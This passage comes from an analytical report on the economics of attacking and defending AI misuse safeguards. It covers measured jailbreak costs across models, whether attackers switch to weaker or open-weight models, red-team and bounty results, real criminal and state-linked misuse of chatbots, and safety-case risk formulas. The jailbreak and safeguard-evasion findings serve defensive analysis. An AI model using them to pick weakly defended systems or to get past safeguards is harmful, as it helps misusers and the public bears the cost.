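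The lack of a common measure is a wider problem. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, to grade each jailbreak by how much capability it unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. This would help modellers, because a jailbreak's benefit to the attacker and the effort of using it enter the payoff separately.

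Together, the results show that safeguards can make jailbreaks tens of times harder to find in the areas where companies have concentrated their work, but not how that gain depends on spending. A modeller would need the companies' budgets to choose between contest functions or to estimate whether the next million dollars would achieve as much as the last.

### Whether attackers move to the weakest system

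A large price gap gives attackers a reason to switch models, but it is not evidence that they do. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes a blocked attacker as "unlikely to give up and walk away" and likely to try several models. Timm and colleagues write more cautiously that attackers "could potentially shop around". FAR.AI measured how well the models resisted attack but did not track whether real attackers switched between them.

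An attacker would have to know which system is weakest to switch sensibly, and the answer can depend on how weakness is measured. Cyber was Grok 4.5's weakest domain by average spending per jailbreak found, at $24. But the estimated price of a first reliable jailbreak was $206 in cyber, the highest of the four domains where FAR.AI found any. One possible reason is that many of the cyber jailbreaks were near-copies of each other, which count for less in the second measure.

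Rankings also change quickly. xAI reports that a later model, Grok 4.6, was the only one to score above 50% on both refusing hazardous biology tasks and completing routine ones in LatchBio's test. That test uses disguised requests rather than jailbreaks, so Grok 4.6 could still be easy to jailbreak. But an attacker who relied on July's ranking in December might choose a poor target.

Attackers also care about what a model can do once they have jailbroken it. Suppose one model costs $100 to jailbreak and a more capable one costs $14,000. The second is the better choice if its extra ability is worth more than $13,900 to the attacker. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. For a $500,000 ransom, raising the chance of payment by 3 percentage points would be worth $15,000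 on average, which is more than the difference in price.

State-backed attackers may care even less about the price. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. The group could have run an open-weight model on its own computers, where no developer could watch it or ban its accounts. Its choice of Claude suggests that it cared more about ability or convenience than about avoiding detection.

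This case counts against the simplest version of the displacement prediction, in which every attacker picks the model with the weakest safeguards. But Anthropic can only catch people who use its models. Its reports omit anyone who stayed away because of the safeguards, so they will tend to understate displacement.

OpenAI has limited evidence of what its users do elsewhere. Its October 2025 threat report describes groups that used several companies' models, including one that used ChatGPT to write instructions for another company's video generator. These groups seem more likely to have been choosing a suitable model for each task than switching because one had refused. A case in its February 2026 report is closer to the prediction. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a smear campaign against a Japanese politician, and ChatGPT refused. The user later returned for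 help editing reports which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead anyway. The refusal may still have made the campaign slower or less effective.

Open-weight models are the obvious choice for anyone who does switch. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that low-skill attackers could bypass the safeguards of the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested. The UK AI Security Institute found that users can cheaply remove the refusal training from such models and switch off any separate filters. In December 2025 it estimated that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed models in ability.

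Safeguards on the leading closed models therefore mainly delay a patient attacker. The institute calls this delay an adaptation buffer, during which governments and companies can prepare for the ability to become widely available. How much six months helps depends on whether defenders can use the time well, for example by patching software or stockpiling vaccines.

A US government order in June 2026 offers a better test of displacement. According to the security company F5 (2026), the order barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models because of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so both models went offline for everyone until the government lifted the order 18 days later. If misusers switch readily, other developers should have detected more misuse during those weeks and less after access returned on 1 July. Ordinary customers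 would have switched too, so those developers should compare the share of their users who broke the rules as well as the number.

Until someone publishes a comparison like that, a planner can reasonably assume that some attackers will switch, but has no good basis for assuming that any particular share of them will.

### Whether the contest settles down

In Bono's model, attackers and defenders gradually approach an equilibrium if the underlying parameters stay fixed. If jailbreaks followed a similar pattern, the effort needed to break the best models should level off.

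Safeguards can look stable over a few weeks. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks how models from ten developers respond to the same 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless. Most models' scores stayed flat between 6 October and 5 November 2026. The main exception was an Anthropic model that answered about 37% of the harmless prompts until early November, when the share rose to about 57%.

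This is weak support for an equilibrium, because nobody was attacking the models in this test. Scores on fixed prompts can stay flat while attackers find new ways around the safeguards, or because the developer has changed nothing. However, developers seem to make changes between releases. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that scores can shift from one day to the next, and treats this as evidence that companies are adjusting the filters around their models.

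Over months, the evidence goes against the prediction. The 40-fold rise in expert time took six months. Timm and colleagues tested the four companies' latest public models in the week of 29 June 2026, and two weeks later three of the four had newer ones. By December, newer generations had replaced those too. Each release can change how strong the defence is and how much an attacker can gain from breaking it, but Bono's proof holds both fixed.

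Attackers also adapt. Davies describes two years in which the institute's red team developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders made progress, and expects attacks to become more complex. The team broke every model it tested during that period. A modeller who recorded only whether a universal jailbreak existed would have seen no change, even though the effort needed to find one rose steeply for some systems.

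A longer test would give a red team the same budget each quarter to attack the newest model. The team would have to be free to invent new attacks, since a fixed set would become less effective over time and make the defence appear to be winning. If the team's success rate fluctuated around a constant level for several years, the contest could usefully be called stable, even though both sides kept changing their methods.

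### Whether strong safeguards put attackers off

The deterrence models predict that attackers will stop trying once an attack takes more effort and money than it is worth to them. Red-team results cannot test this, because professional testers earn a salary even when every attempt fails. Testing the prediction requires counts of real attempts before and after a safeguard improves, and a way to tell malicious users from curious ones.

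That second requirement is hard to meet. Constantin reports that hundreds of people asked ChatGPT about poisons after OpenAI upgraded the underlying model in summer 2025, and that biology experts judged some of its answers "dangerously accurate". Some may have meant harm, while others may have been writing crime novels or seeing what the new model would do, so a fall in the number of such questions would not show that a safeguard had deterred any poisoners.

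Individual cases give mixed evidence on whether refusals deter attackers. Google's January 2025 report on the misuse of its Gemini model describes an attacker who tried a public jailbreak, met with a refusal and abandoned the session. In November 2025 Google described another attacker, linked to China, who came back after a refusal with a different approach and got useful help. The first case is consistent with deterrence, but Google would have seen the same thing if the attacker had switched to another company's model.

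The payoffs in the known criminal cases also suggest that deterring serious attackers by cost alone would be expensive. A $14,000 jailbreak is cheap for someone demanding a $500,000 ransom, provided that the jailbreak makes a real difference to the crime. That price might well deter a fraudster who expects to make a few hundred dollars.

Many people attack chatbots for reasons that have little to do with crime. Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to break anonymised models for prizes. The November 2026 competition had 4,508 participants, who sent 5.7 million messages, an average of about 1,260 each. They broke a model on 2.8% of attempts, from 0.3% for the most resistant model to 11.4% for the least resistant. Nearly three quarters of the participants never broke a model.

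Money can explain only part of this persistence. Gray Swan has paid a little over $1 million across 19 competitions and 8.5 million conversations, or about 12 cents per conversation. A few skilled people may be well paid for their time, but most participants presumably take part for practice, reputation or fun. People attacked Anthropic's 2025 public challenge during its first two days, before the company offered any prize.

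A stronger defence can make success more valuable to an attacker who wants a reputation. In Majumdar and Chavan's discovery race, the deterrence threshold *θ* rises in proportion to the value of success. If *θ* is 4, raising the product of the discovery and repair rates from 1 to 4 deters an attacker whose reward stays the same. But if beating the stronger system brings four times as much prestige, *θ* rises to 16, and the attacker keeps going and succeeds half the time, as before. Someone who enjoys the search for its own sake loses almost nothing by searching, so *θ* is practically unlimited and no amount of defence will make that person stop.

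Most hobbyists don't want to build a weapon, but failing to deter them can still cause harm, because a hobbyist who publishes a jailbreak makes attacks easier for everyone else, including people whom the original difficulty would have deterred. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that some of the working jailbreaks in FAR.AI's study used components that anyone could find online in about 15 minutes. A defender who plans only for profit-seeking attackers will therefore overestimate the resources those attackers need.

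Bounties are useful even though they do not deter anyone, because they give hobbyists a reason to report jailbreaks privately, which helps the developer fix them before criminals learn of them. A public post may bring a hobbyist more prestige than a confidential report, so the developer could credit people openly once it has fixed the flaws they found.

The June 2026 shutdown gave attackers another incentive to find jailbreaks. F5 reports that Anthropic objected to the order, arguing that every deployed model is subject to narrow jailbreaks. If a narrow jailbreak can take a product offline for 18 days, a rival or a hostile government has more to gain from finding one, even if it has no interest in the harmful answers. A regulator who wants to discourage attacks would need to consider this incentive when deciding which jailbreaks justify a recall.

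So the deterrence prediction is wrong for a large group of people who attack chatbots and untested for most of the people it was meant to describe. A company may still have good reasons to aim for deterrence, but it shouldn't count on attempts stopping at a calculated threshold.

### Whether repairs add up

Majumdar and Chavan's coverage theorem guarantees that lasting repairs will eventually block every attack on a finite list. FAR.AI's roughly 100 million combinations form such a list, and the two strongest models come close to that result, with no universal jailbreak among the 1,500 combinations tested. Timm and colleagues credit more than a year of work on layered defences, in which one filter can catch what another misses. Such improvements presumably block whole families of attacks at once, which makes the long list manageable.

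The list may still contain many working attacks. If 0.3% of the 100 million combinations were universal jailbreaks, there would be 300,000 of them, and a random sample of 1,000 combinations would still miss them all about 5% of the time. An attacker would need only one, though it would be hard to find by chance.

Companies can repair a single known weakness quickly. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and found a weakness in the model's inner layer of protection. OpenAI fixed it before SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November. After the June shutdown, Anthropic added a filter that blocks the reported jailbreak in more than 99% of tests, according to F5. The filter also flags some legitimate coding requests, a drawback that the theorem does not include.

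The theorem also requires that later updates never undo a repair, and this condition often fails. An early version of an older model, GPT-6 Astra, refused such requests when SecureBio tested it with the outer filters off, so the weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra appeared or reappeared between the two models. Outside testers caught it before release, which supports Majumdar and Chavan's advice to repeat old tests on every new version.

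DeepSeek seems not to have done this, or not to have acted on the results. *Security Stress Test* reports that a public jailbreak for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's predecessor worked unchanged on the new model. Because the jailbreak was already public, the difficulty of discovering it can't explain the failure. A theorem about how long it takes to find every attack is little help in predicting what happens when a developer doesn't block known ones.

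Progress can also be limited to one domain. FAR.AI's expert combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biological misuse of Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more, and the random search found more of them overall. Repeated fixes may have removed most of the known vulnerabilities in biology, but a developer who checked only that domain would not have noticed that the system was getting no safer in the others.

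## What security economics found about real attackers and defenders

When DeepSeek left a public jailbreak working in its new model, people outside the company would have suffered most of any resulting harm. The game models described so far mostly assume that the defender suffers the losses from an attack. Security economics, which studies how incentives shape attack and defence, began by questioning that assumption.

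### Who pays when security fails

In 2001 the computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. Problems are likely when the people who could protect a system are not the ones who suffer when it fails.

Anderson's main example is fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to show that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries became careless and eventually faced epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud, even though they spent less on security.

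Suppose fraud costs $1 million a year, and a safeguard costing $200,000 a year would halve it. A bank that bears the whole loss would save $500,000 and buy the safeguard, but a bank that can pass 90% of the loss to its customers would save only $50,000 and wouldn't buy it. The second bank would also underinvest if it applied the Gordon-Loeb rule to only its own losses.

The four countries differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't establish how much of the gap came from liability. But the comparison is evidence against using a defender's spending as a measure of its security.

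Incentives can also distort the tests that supply a model's inputs. Under the Orange Book, an early American scheme, the government evaluated the products it meant to rely on. Under the later Common Criteria, the seller chooses and pays a commercial laboratory, so it can shop around for the one that asks the fewest questions. The Common Criteria approach had not proved satisfactory in any of the about half a dozen disputed evaluations Anderson had worked on. An AI developer that picks and pays its own red team faces the same temptation to choose a lenient one.

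### When security depends on several parties

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* distinguishes three ways several parties' efforts can combine. If they build one city wall together, its strength may depend on their total effort. If each builds a section, attackers will climb the lowest one, so security depends on the weakest party. If each builds a complete wall around the city, security depends on the party that builds the highest one.

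Suppose company A loses 20 if a shared system fails, company B loses 4, and each unit of effort costs 1. The probability of failure is *e*^(−*F*), where *F* is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of their efforts. Each company wants to add effort until another unit would save it only 1. For A this happens when the failure probability is 1/20, or 5%, and for B when it is 1/4, or 25%. The results are:

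| Security depends on | Failure probability if each company looks after itself | Failure probability that is best for both together |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 5% | 4% |
| The weakest party | 25% | 8% |
| The best party | 5% | 4% |

When security depends on total effort or on the best party's effort, A does all the work and B free rides. When it depends on the weakest party's effort, B stops at 25%, and A has no reason to do more because extra effort would achieve nothing. Both stopping at 25% is the best result they can expect without coordination, and if each expected the other to do nothing, neither would do anything.

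The remedies differ too. When security depends on total effort, Varian shows that a fine equal to everyone else's losses gives the right incentive to the party that can provide effort at the lowest cost. When security depends on the weakest party, making one party pay for every failure does not work in general. A court or regulator has to set a standard of care and hold liable only those who fall below it.

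A criminal who can use any of several chatbots needs only the least protected one, so the large price gaps between AI models make misuse look like a weakest-party problem. Extra effort by the most careful developer then does little to prevent misuse, but a minimum standard for all developers could prevent much of it. Finding flaws in open-source software is closer to the best-party case, because one company's fixes protect everyone who installs them. Other companies therefore have a reason to leave the work to that company. A game with only one defender cannot represent either problem.

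### Why most people escape attack

Careless internet users are hacked less often than they would be if attackers always found the weakest point. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, cite a survey in which 20% of people had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password. Yet estimates put the share of users whose accounts were hijacked each year below 5%.

Their explanation is that most attackers want money and attack in bulk. An attack on *N* users is worthwhile only if:

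(1 − *b*) × Σ *p*ᵢ*G*ᵢ > *C*(*N*)

Here *b* is the chance that a bank or other service stops the fraud, *p*ᵢ is the chance that the attack works on user *i*, *G*ᵢ is the gain from that user, and *C*(*N*) is the cost of attacking all of them. The attack has to be profitable on average across all users, including those on whom it fails.

Suppose 1% of people use their dog's name as a bank password, and a program can find the dog's name online for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. If these are independent, the attack works on one person in a million. With $100 in each account, it earns a hundredth of a cent per person tried. If 100 attackers have the same idea, they all break into the same accounts, so each earns a hundredth of that.

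Someone with a bad password is therefore safer because other people have good ones. Florêncio and Herley recognise this as Varian's total-effort case, including its free riders. The percentages in the example are assumptions, so the example shows how the explanation could work but doesn't measure what attackers earn.

Criminals who research their victims one at a time have trouble finding the profitable ones. Herley's *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* considers an attack that would be profitable against one person in 10,000, where the criminal breaks even if one attempt in 20 succeeds. The criminal has to find a visible sign that is 500 times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else. For comparison, a positive mammogram is about 14 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it. Herley's earlier paper, *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from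 Nigeria?* (2012), uses the same difficulty to explain why scammers tell an implausible story. It puts off sceptical people, who would only waste the scammer's time.

A thief who breaks into a bank account may still earn nothing, because banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers. Thieves therefore recruit "money mules", who receive the stolen money and send it on by an irreversible method. Each mule is useful only once or twice, and Herley argues that the supply of mules limits this crime more than the supply of stolen passwords does. A game that gives the attacker a payoff for getting in would leave out this limit.

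### Attackers who put off work

Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, tested a related idea on records of real attacks. In their model, writing a new exploit is expensive, while reusing an old one costs almost nothing. The old exploit earns less as users install patches, and the attacker writes a new one only when doing so becomes worth the expense.

An attacker who can already break into machines running one version of a program gains no new machines from a second exploit for that version. The model therefore predicts that attackers who work in bulk will mostly use one exploit per software version. It also predicts that they will prefer flaws that are easy to exploit and will typically take more than 100 days to move to a new one.

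The data came from Symantec security software on more than a million computers and covered up to three years. The two million attack signatures in the paper's subtitle are really about 2.3 million records of pairs of attacks. These records involve only about 1,500 distinct signatures, which are the patterns the software uses to recognise an attack.

In every category of software, the second attack most often used the same flaw as the first. Even when the attacks were 1,000 days apart, the second reused the flaw in about 20% of cases. Internet Explorer was an apparent exception to the rule of one exploit per version, caused by a single pair of flaws with nearly identical exploit code. The results for server software were inconclusive.

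The evidence that attackers reuse old exploits is much stronger than the evidence for why they do. The statistical model explains only about 10% of the variation in how many machines were attacked. In its simplest version, leaving out users' characteristics reverses the sign of the estimated effect of the delay between attacks. Allodi and colleagues acknowledge that a shortage of people able to write exploits could produce a similar pattern, but they doubt this explanation because many sellers compete in underground markets.

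Either explanation would help a defender decide what to fix first. *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (Allodi, 2018) reports that 10% of flaws attracted 90% of attacks across most types of software. A company that cannot patch everything can start with the flaws that criminals already use. This advice does not cover well-resourced groups that pick a particular victim, which the work-averse model excludes by design.

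### Following the money behind spam

Most work against spam focused on filtering emails, blocking web addresses and shutting down sites. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues examined the whole business instead in *Click Trajectories* (2011). They gathered nearly a billion web addresses from three months of spam, followed the links and made more than 100 purchases.

One of their examples began with an email advertising Viagra, sent by a network of hijacked computers. The link used a Russian domain, and a server in China directed the browser to a website hosted in Brazil. The payment page was hosted in Turkey, and a bank in Azerbaijan took the money. The pills arrived ten days later from India.

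Spammers had many ways to replace a blocked domain or server, but few banks would take their payments. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) reports that banks in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts and Nevis handled payments for 95% of the spam-advertised medicines, replica goods and software in the study, and that spammers rarely changed banks because switching was expensive. The researchers suggested that card networks refuse payments to known spammers' accounts, according to Discover's *How to stop spammers*.

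A game between a spammer and an email provider would have left out this defence, because the bank is not a player and the provider has no move that affects payment. The omission would make the defender's position look worse than it is, whereas the target missing from the guard example made the calculated loss too low. Solving the game more carefully would not have revealed the banks, because finding them required buying the pills.

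The study showed where spammers were vulnerable, but not how they would respond to pressure there. Virus Bulletin warned that spammers had recovered from serious blows before, and that much spam did not sell goods directly. In a 2012 follow-up, Damon McCoy and colleagues found that sellers lost their bank accounts after brand owners complained to the card networks, and that the accounts were slow and expensive to replace. This is stronger evidence for targeting sellers' bank accounts than the fact that sellers relied on only a few banks.

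### Claims that no evidence could refute

Security advice often includes the claim that a defence is necessary, meaning that anyone without it is insecure. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that no observation can refute such a claim. A breach shows that a system was insecure, but a system that has gone a year without one could still be breached later. Herley had used a six-letter password at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble, and even that does not prove that longer passwords are unnecessary.

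By contrast, a single breach of a system that has a defence refutes the claim that the defence is sufficient. Evidence can therefore add items to a list of required defences but never remove any. Over time the list fills with measures that may be useless, and nobody has a sound way to rank them.

Mathematical proof does not solve the problem because, as Herley points out, a proof can show that a defence is necessary only if it starts with enough assumptions about what attackers can do. In the two-target game, simple arithmetic shows that the defender has to guard the second target at least a third of the time to keep the average loss to 2 or less against every attacker, but that doesn't mean someone will attack the second target if a real defender never guards it. If no attack comes, a supporter of the model can always say that attackers have not noticed yet.

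The deterrence threshold in Majumdar and Chavan's discovery race has the same weakness in practice. Unless someone measures *θ* in advance, the model is compatible with a breach at a company above the threshold, which may have underestimated *θ*, and with no breaches at a company below it, which may have been lucky.

A deadline would make the claim testable. For example, a modeller could predict that at least 30% of companies below the threshold will have a breach within a year. Herley's argument does not apply to this prediction, because the prediction could turn out to be false when the year ends. A developer should ask for a similar prediction before accepting that a game has shown that a safeguard is necessary.

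This is harder for catastrophes, since even a badly protected world might go decades without one. An untestable claim can still be true, and waiting for evidence could be disastrous. But the argument for the safeguard then depends on the assumptions about attackers, and a modeller should defend those directly instead of citing the proof.

### Whether AI removes the old limits

Many of the limits on profit-seeking attackers come from the need for labour. Someone has to write the exploits, choose the victims and persuade them to pay, and AI can now do much of this work.

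Vauda's *Failure got cheap* describes a simple model from *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, a 2025 paper by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues. In this model, the value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and writing the exploit. If each victim yields $10 and the exploit costs $100,000, an attacker needs 10,000 vulnerable users to break even. If AI cuts the cost to $1,000, the attacker needs only 100, and thousands of obscure programs become worthwhile targets.

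The work-averse model has the same implication. As the work needed to create a new exploit approaches zero, its attacker becomes the traditional attacker, who may use any flaw at any time. The Internet Explorer exception is a small piece of evidence for this, because attackers used a second flaw when the exploit required almost no extra work.

AI also makes it easier to choose victims. If it cut the cost of each attempt a hundredfold, Herley's criminal would break even with one success in 2,000 instead of one in 20. The criminal would then need a sign only 5 times as common among profitable victims as among others, and a test as good as a mammogram can easily do better than that. AI might also research each victim without taking any human time. In a 2024 experiment by Fred Heiding and colleagues with 101 participants, 54% clicked on links in emails that an AI system had researched and written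 on its own. The click rate was the same for emails by human experts and 12% for generic emails.

Getting the money out may remain difficult for longer, since a chatbot cannot act as a money mule. But AI can help criminals demand payment from victims directly. Carlini and colleagues had a model search a public archive of Enron emails, and it found evidence of an affair that a criminal could have used for blackmail. In the extortion campaign that Anthropic reported in August 2025, the criminal used Claude to analyse stolen financial records and decide how much to demand.

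Cheap attacks will also attract more attackers, who will often find the same victims. By Florêncio and Herley's reasoning, this competition reduces the average attacker's profit. It helps victims less, because the first attacker to reach them may still rob them.

Defenders get cheaper labour too, and Anderson's paper contains a race that shows why the amount matters. A program has a million bugs, and finding any particular one takes a billion hours of testing on average. An attacker with 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug. A defender with 10 million hours finds about 10,000 (Anderson gives 100,000, but the stated rates imply the lower number), so it has only a 1% chance of having found the attacker's bug. The following table shows what happens if AI multiplies both sides' hours:

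| Increase in both sides' testing | Bugs the attacker finds in a year | Of these, bugs the defender missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 100 times | 100 | 37 |
| 1,000 times | 1,000 | 0.05 |

This is the rise and fall that Garfinkel and Dafoe describe. The same caveats about neglectful defenders and slow patching apply to the last row.

The evidence that attacks are becoming cheaper is strong. If a real attempt cost only $168, as each of GPT-6.2 Astra's test runs did, and the average ransom were $10,000, one paying victim in every 59 attempts would cover the cost.

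There is less evidence that criminals have already changed which flaws and victims they choose. Allodi and colleagues collected their data in 2013. If the old limits are disappearing, repeating their test on records from 2026 should show attackers using more exploits per software version and adopting new ones much sooner.

### Attackers who do not need a profit

Seeking profit at scale is a good description of fraud and much other cybercrime, but a poor one of someone who wants to release a pathogen. That person does not have to make money from access or repeat a successful attack, and would need only one success among many failures.

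Florêncio and Herley exclude attackers with motives other than money and attackers who target one particular victim. They accept that even slight weaknesses matter against the second kind. So the finding that most weaknesses go unexploited should not reassure a developer whose chatbot could help with a biological attack.

Someone intent on mass killing can still be stopped if an attack requires more money, skill or time than they have, whereas a fraudster gives up when an attack costs more than it earns. A jailbreak that costs $14,000 is out of reach for a person with $5,000, however much they want to succeed. A developer planning for attempts at mass killing therefore needs to estimate attackers' resources, which may be easier than valuing their goals.

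The work-averse model may also be partly right about these attackers. Someone with little skill will probably try a published jailbreak before inventing one, so blocking known jailbreaks is worthwhile whatever the attacker's motive. Other defences are still needed, because a determined attacker may keep looking after the known jailbreaks fail.

Anderson's point about incentives applies even more strongly to catastrophes. A company can lose no more than it owns, while a pandemic could cost society far more. Even a law that made developers liable for all the harm they caused would therefore give them too little reason to prevent the worst cases. Varian's standard of care would have the same weakness if courts enforced it only after a disaster, so someone would have to check compliance beforehand.

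The spam study's method is also useful here, but its remedy, cutting off card payments, would do little against someone with nothing to sell. A person with instructions for a pathogen still has to make it, and may have to order synthetic DNA from a company that screens its customers. A game model with only a chatbot and its user omits that company. Researchers could test the screening without waiting for an attack by placing harmless trial orders under official supervision, much as Levchenko and colleagues bought from the spammers.

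## Using a model inside a safety decision

A game that included the DNA supplier, the banks and everyone else who might stop an attack would soon become too complicated to solve. A developer deciding on a release has to use a simpler model, so it must judge what it can learn from one. Economists have argued about this for decades because their models unrealistically assume that people are perfectly rational.

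### Fables, credible worlds and analogies

Rubinstein (2006), in *Dilemmas of an Economic Theorist*, compares economic models to fables. A fable leaves out most of real life, which makes its moral easier to see. On this view, the moral of the two-target game is that a guard who always stands in the same place invites an attack elsewhere, and the exact share of attacks on each target is not part of that moral.

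Rubinstein's best argument is that stricter standards would leave no models at all. Someone can always design an experiment that refutes a set of assumptions, and even sensible assumptions lead to absurd results somewhere. In one example, a man prefers one apple today to two tomorrow. A few more ordinary assumptions imply that he would give up an apple a day for the rest of his life, starting on day 18, to have a single apple now. Rubinstein thinks such a result shows where a model stops being reasonable but doesn't necessarily make the model uninteresting. Similarly, Han and Zhu's jailbreak game is still instructive even though its best policy is to refuse every message.

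Rubinstein accepts that, on the fable view, very few models in economic theory are fit for giving serious advice. A safety team that takes this view can use a game to notice a danger, but not to set a budget or a release date.

Sugden (2023), in *Good and bad justifications of analytical modelling*, expects more from a model. Sugden's "credible worlds" are imaginary but realistic, like the world of a good novel. The main example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which coins on a checkerboard stand for two groups of people. Each coin moves if too few of its neighbours are of its own kind. Even a mild preference for similar neighbours produces sharply divided neighbourhoods, much like those in real cities, so it is reasonable to suspect that the same process is at work there, although no city is laid out like a checkerboard. The work-averse attacker is credible in the same way,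 because real criminals keep reusing old exploits.

Sugden also says theorists act in bad faith if they present a model as an explanation of real events and then call it "merely an exercise" when a well-informed audience objects. An AI developer would do the same if it showed its board a risk estimate and later told outside critics that the numbers were only illustrative.

*Economic Models as Analogies* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues, 2013) treats a model as an invented case to weigh alongside real ones. Its example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. If players care only about money, the second should accept even a tiny share, but people in experiments often refuse. Their refusals would refute the model as a general law, but someone predicting a new negotiation can keep both the model and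 the experiment as cases and ask which one the negotiation resembles more.

This is close to how a careful decision-maker already works, and it allows several kinds of imperfect evidence to be weighed together. Its weakness is that the mathematics doesn't determine how similar a model is to the real case, so a developer eager to release can always find a reassuring model and declare it similar.

Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2018), in *Economics*, add that theory can help expose weak arguments as well as make predictions. For example, Landolt and colleagues' finding that better tools for everyone need not favour the defence weakens arguments that assume they will.

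### What made the spectrum auctions work

In 1993 the US Congress allowed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to auction licences to use the radio spectrum. Seven auctions between 1994 and 1996 sold several thousand licences for $20 billion, more than the government or the industry had expected. In *Progress in Economics*, Alexandrova and Northcott contrast these results with earlier failures elsewhere. In New Zealand, a student bid $5 for a television licence and paid nothing, because the winner owed the second-highest bid and nobody else had bid.

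*Building economic machines* (Guala, 2001) describes the FCC auctions as one of the few cases of economic engineering that have been widely acclaimed and copied. This makes them a good test of what a simplified model can contribute to an expensive decision.

John McMillan and Preston McAfee, two theorists who worked on the design of the FCC's licence auction, gave game theory much of the credit for it. If the FCC had sold the licences one at a time, as auctioneers usually do, a phone company that wanted licences for neighbouring areas would have had to bid on the first without knowing the price of the second. The theorists therefore favoured selling all the licences at once over many rounds, and the FCC chose this unfamiliar design over well-tested alternatives.

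Theory helped identify what to consider on other questions but didn't settle them. For example, open bidding lets companies learn from each other's bids, so they worry less about overpaying and may bid more, but it also helps them collude to keep prices low. No model showed which effect would be larger, and none covered the whole auction.

The experimental economist Charles Plott reports in *Laboratory Experimental Testbeds* that his team's experiments informed the broad rules, the software and the running of the first auction. In some trials, bidders stayed in an auction only to push up a rival's price, and they did this more when they could see that rivals were still bidding. That information was hard to hide, because a key click or a blinking screen could reveal it. The effect of one rule also depended on the others, so the team had to test complete packages of rules and software.

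The team first had students bid with the FCC's own software, using licence values that the experimenters assigned. It then paid the same students to look for ways to derail the auction, much as a red team would. Finally, it checked the software's calculations with a separate program. Because the experimenters had set the values, they could tell whether the laboratory prices were efficient. Guala later described how they compared these prices with those in the real auction. Prices moved in similar ways in both, which is some evidence that the real prices were efficient too, although the experimenters had to guess what the licences were worth to real bidders.

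Alexandrova (2008), in *What Experimental Economics Teaches Us About Models*, concludes that a model is an "open formula". It suggests that a feature causes a behaviour in some situation, but doesn't specify the situation, which has to be identified by experiment. For instance, Majumdar and Chavan's discovery race suggests that faster repair makes breaches rarer, but a developer still has to find out whether this is true of its own system.

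This account of the auctions is better than one that credits theory alone, because only the experiments tested the final package. But a rulebook of more than 130 pages has too many possible variations to test blindly, and theory helped the designers choose which ones were worth trying. The revenue doesn't show how much credit each deserves, because nobody sold the same licences under different rules, and they might have fetched a great deal under several designs.

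The designers also did not anticipate that some bidders in FCC auctions would use the last three digits of their bids to signal to rivals, which cost them almost nothing. Klemperer (2002), an auction theorist, considers most of the auction literature much less useful for auction design than attention to collusion and to rules that deter bidders from entering. Knowledge Problem's *FCC Auction Design* sums up the experimenters' outlook as a choice between learning from mistakes cheaply in the laboratory and expensively in the field.

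AI developers can copy part of this method by testing filters, account checks and bans as one system and paying people to break it. But they cannot make criminals follow rules the way an auctioneer can with bidders, or give a red team a criminal's motives the way experimenters can give students a reason to want a licence. The auctions are therefore better evidence for testing whole systems than for trusting predictions about attackers.

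### A model built for a release decision

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) write one in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* for an imaginary developer that wants to release a chatbot. The developer has to show that the release would add no more than a chosen amount of expected harm. The case covers misuse by novices who have less than $30,000 and little relevant experience, and who each spend more than two weeks on an attempt.

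The estimate relies on three curves. The first shows how a misuser's chance of success depends on the time spent. The second shows how long different misusers are willing to keep trying, and the third shows how much time they need to get around the safeguards.

Suppose *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after *t* hours, and *f*(*t*) describes how misusers' time budgets are spread. If there are *a* attempts a year and each success causes harm *D* on average, the expected harm per year is:

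*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

The integral is the average chance of success across all misusers. Safeguards lower it by using up their time. If an unprotected chatbot would answer *Q* useful requests an hour, then *r* requests take *r*/*Q* hours. Safeguards add *E*(*r*) hours of evasion, so the misuser reaches the same chance of success later:

*p*_safe(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_open(*r*/*Q*)

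The added risk is *R* with the safeguarded chatbot minus *R* with no chatbot. The published formula for *R* with no chatbot uses the success curve for an unprotected chatbot. This must be a misprint, because it would make releasing the safeguarded chatbot appear to reduce the risk.

The inputs come from very different places:

| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| Time needed to evade the safeguards | Red team |
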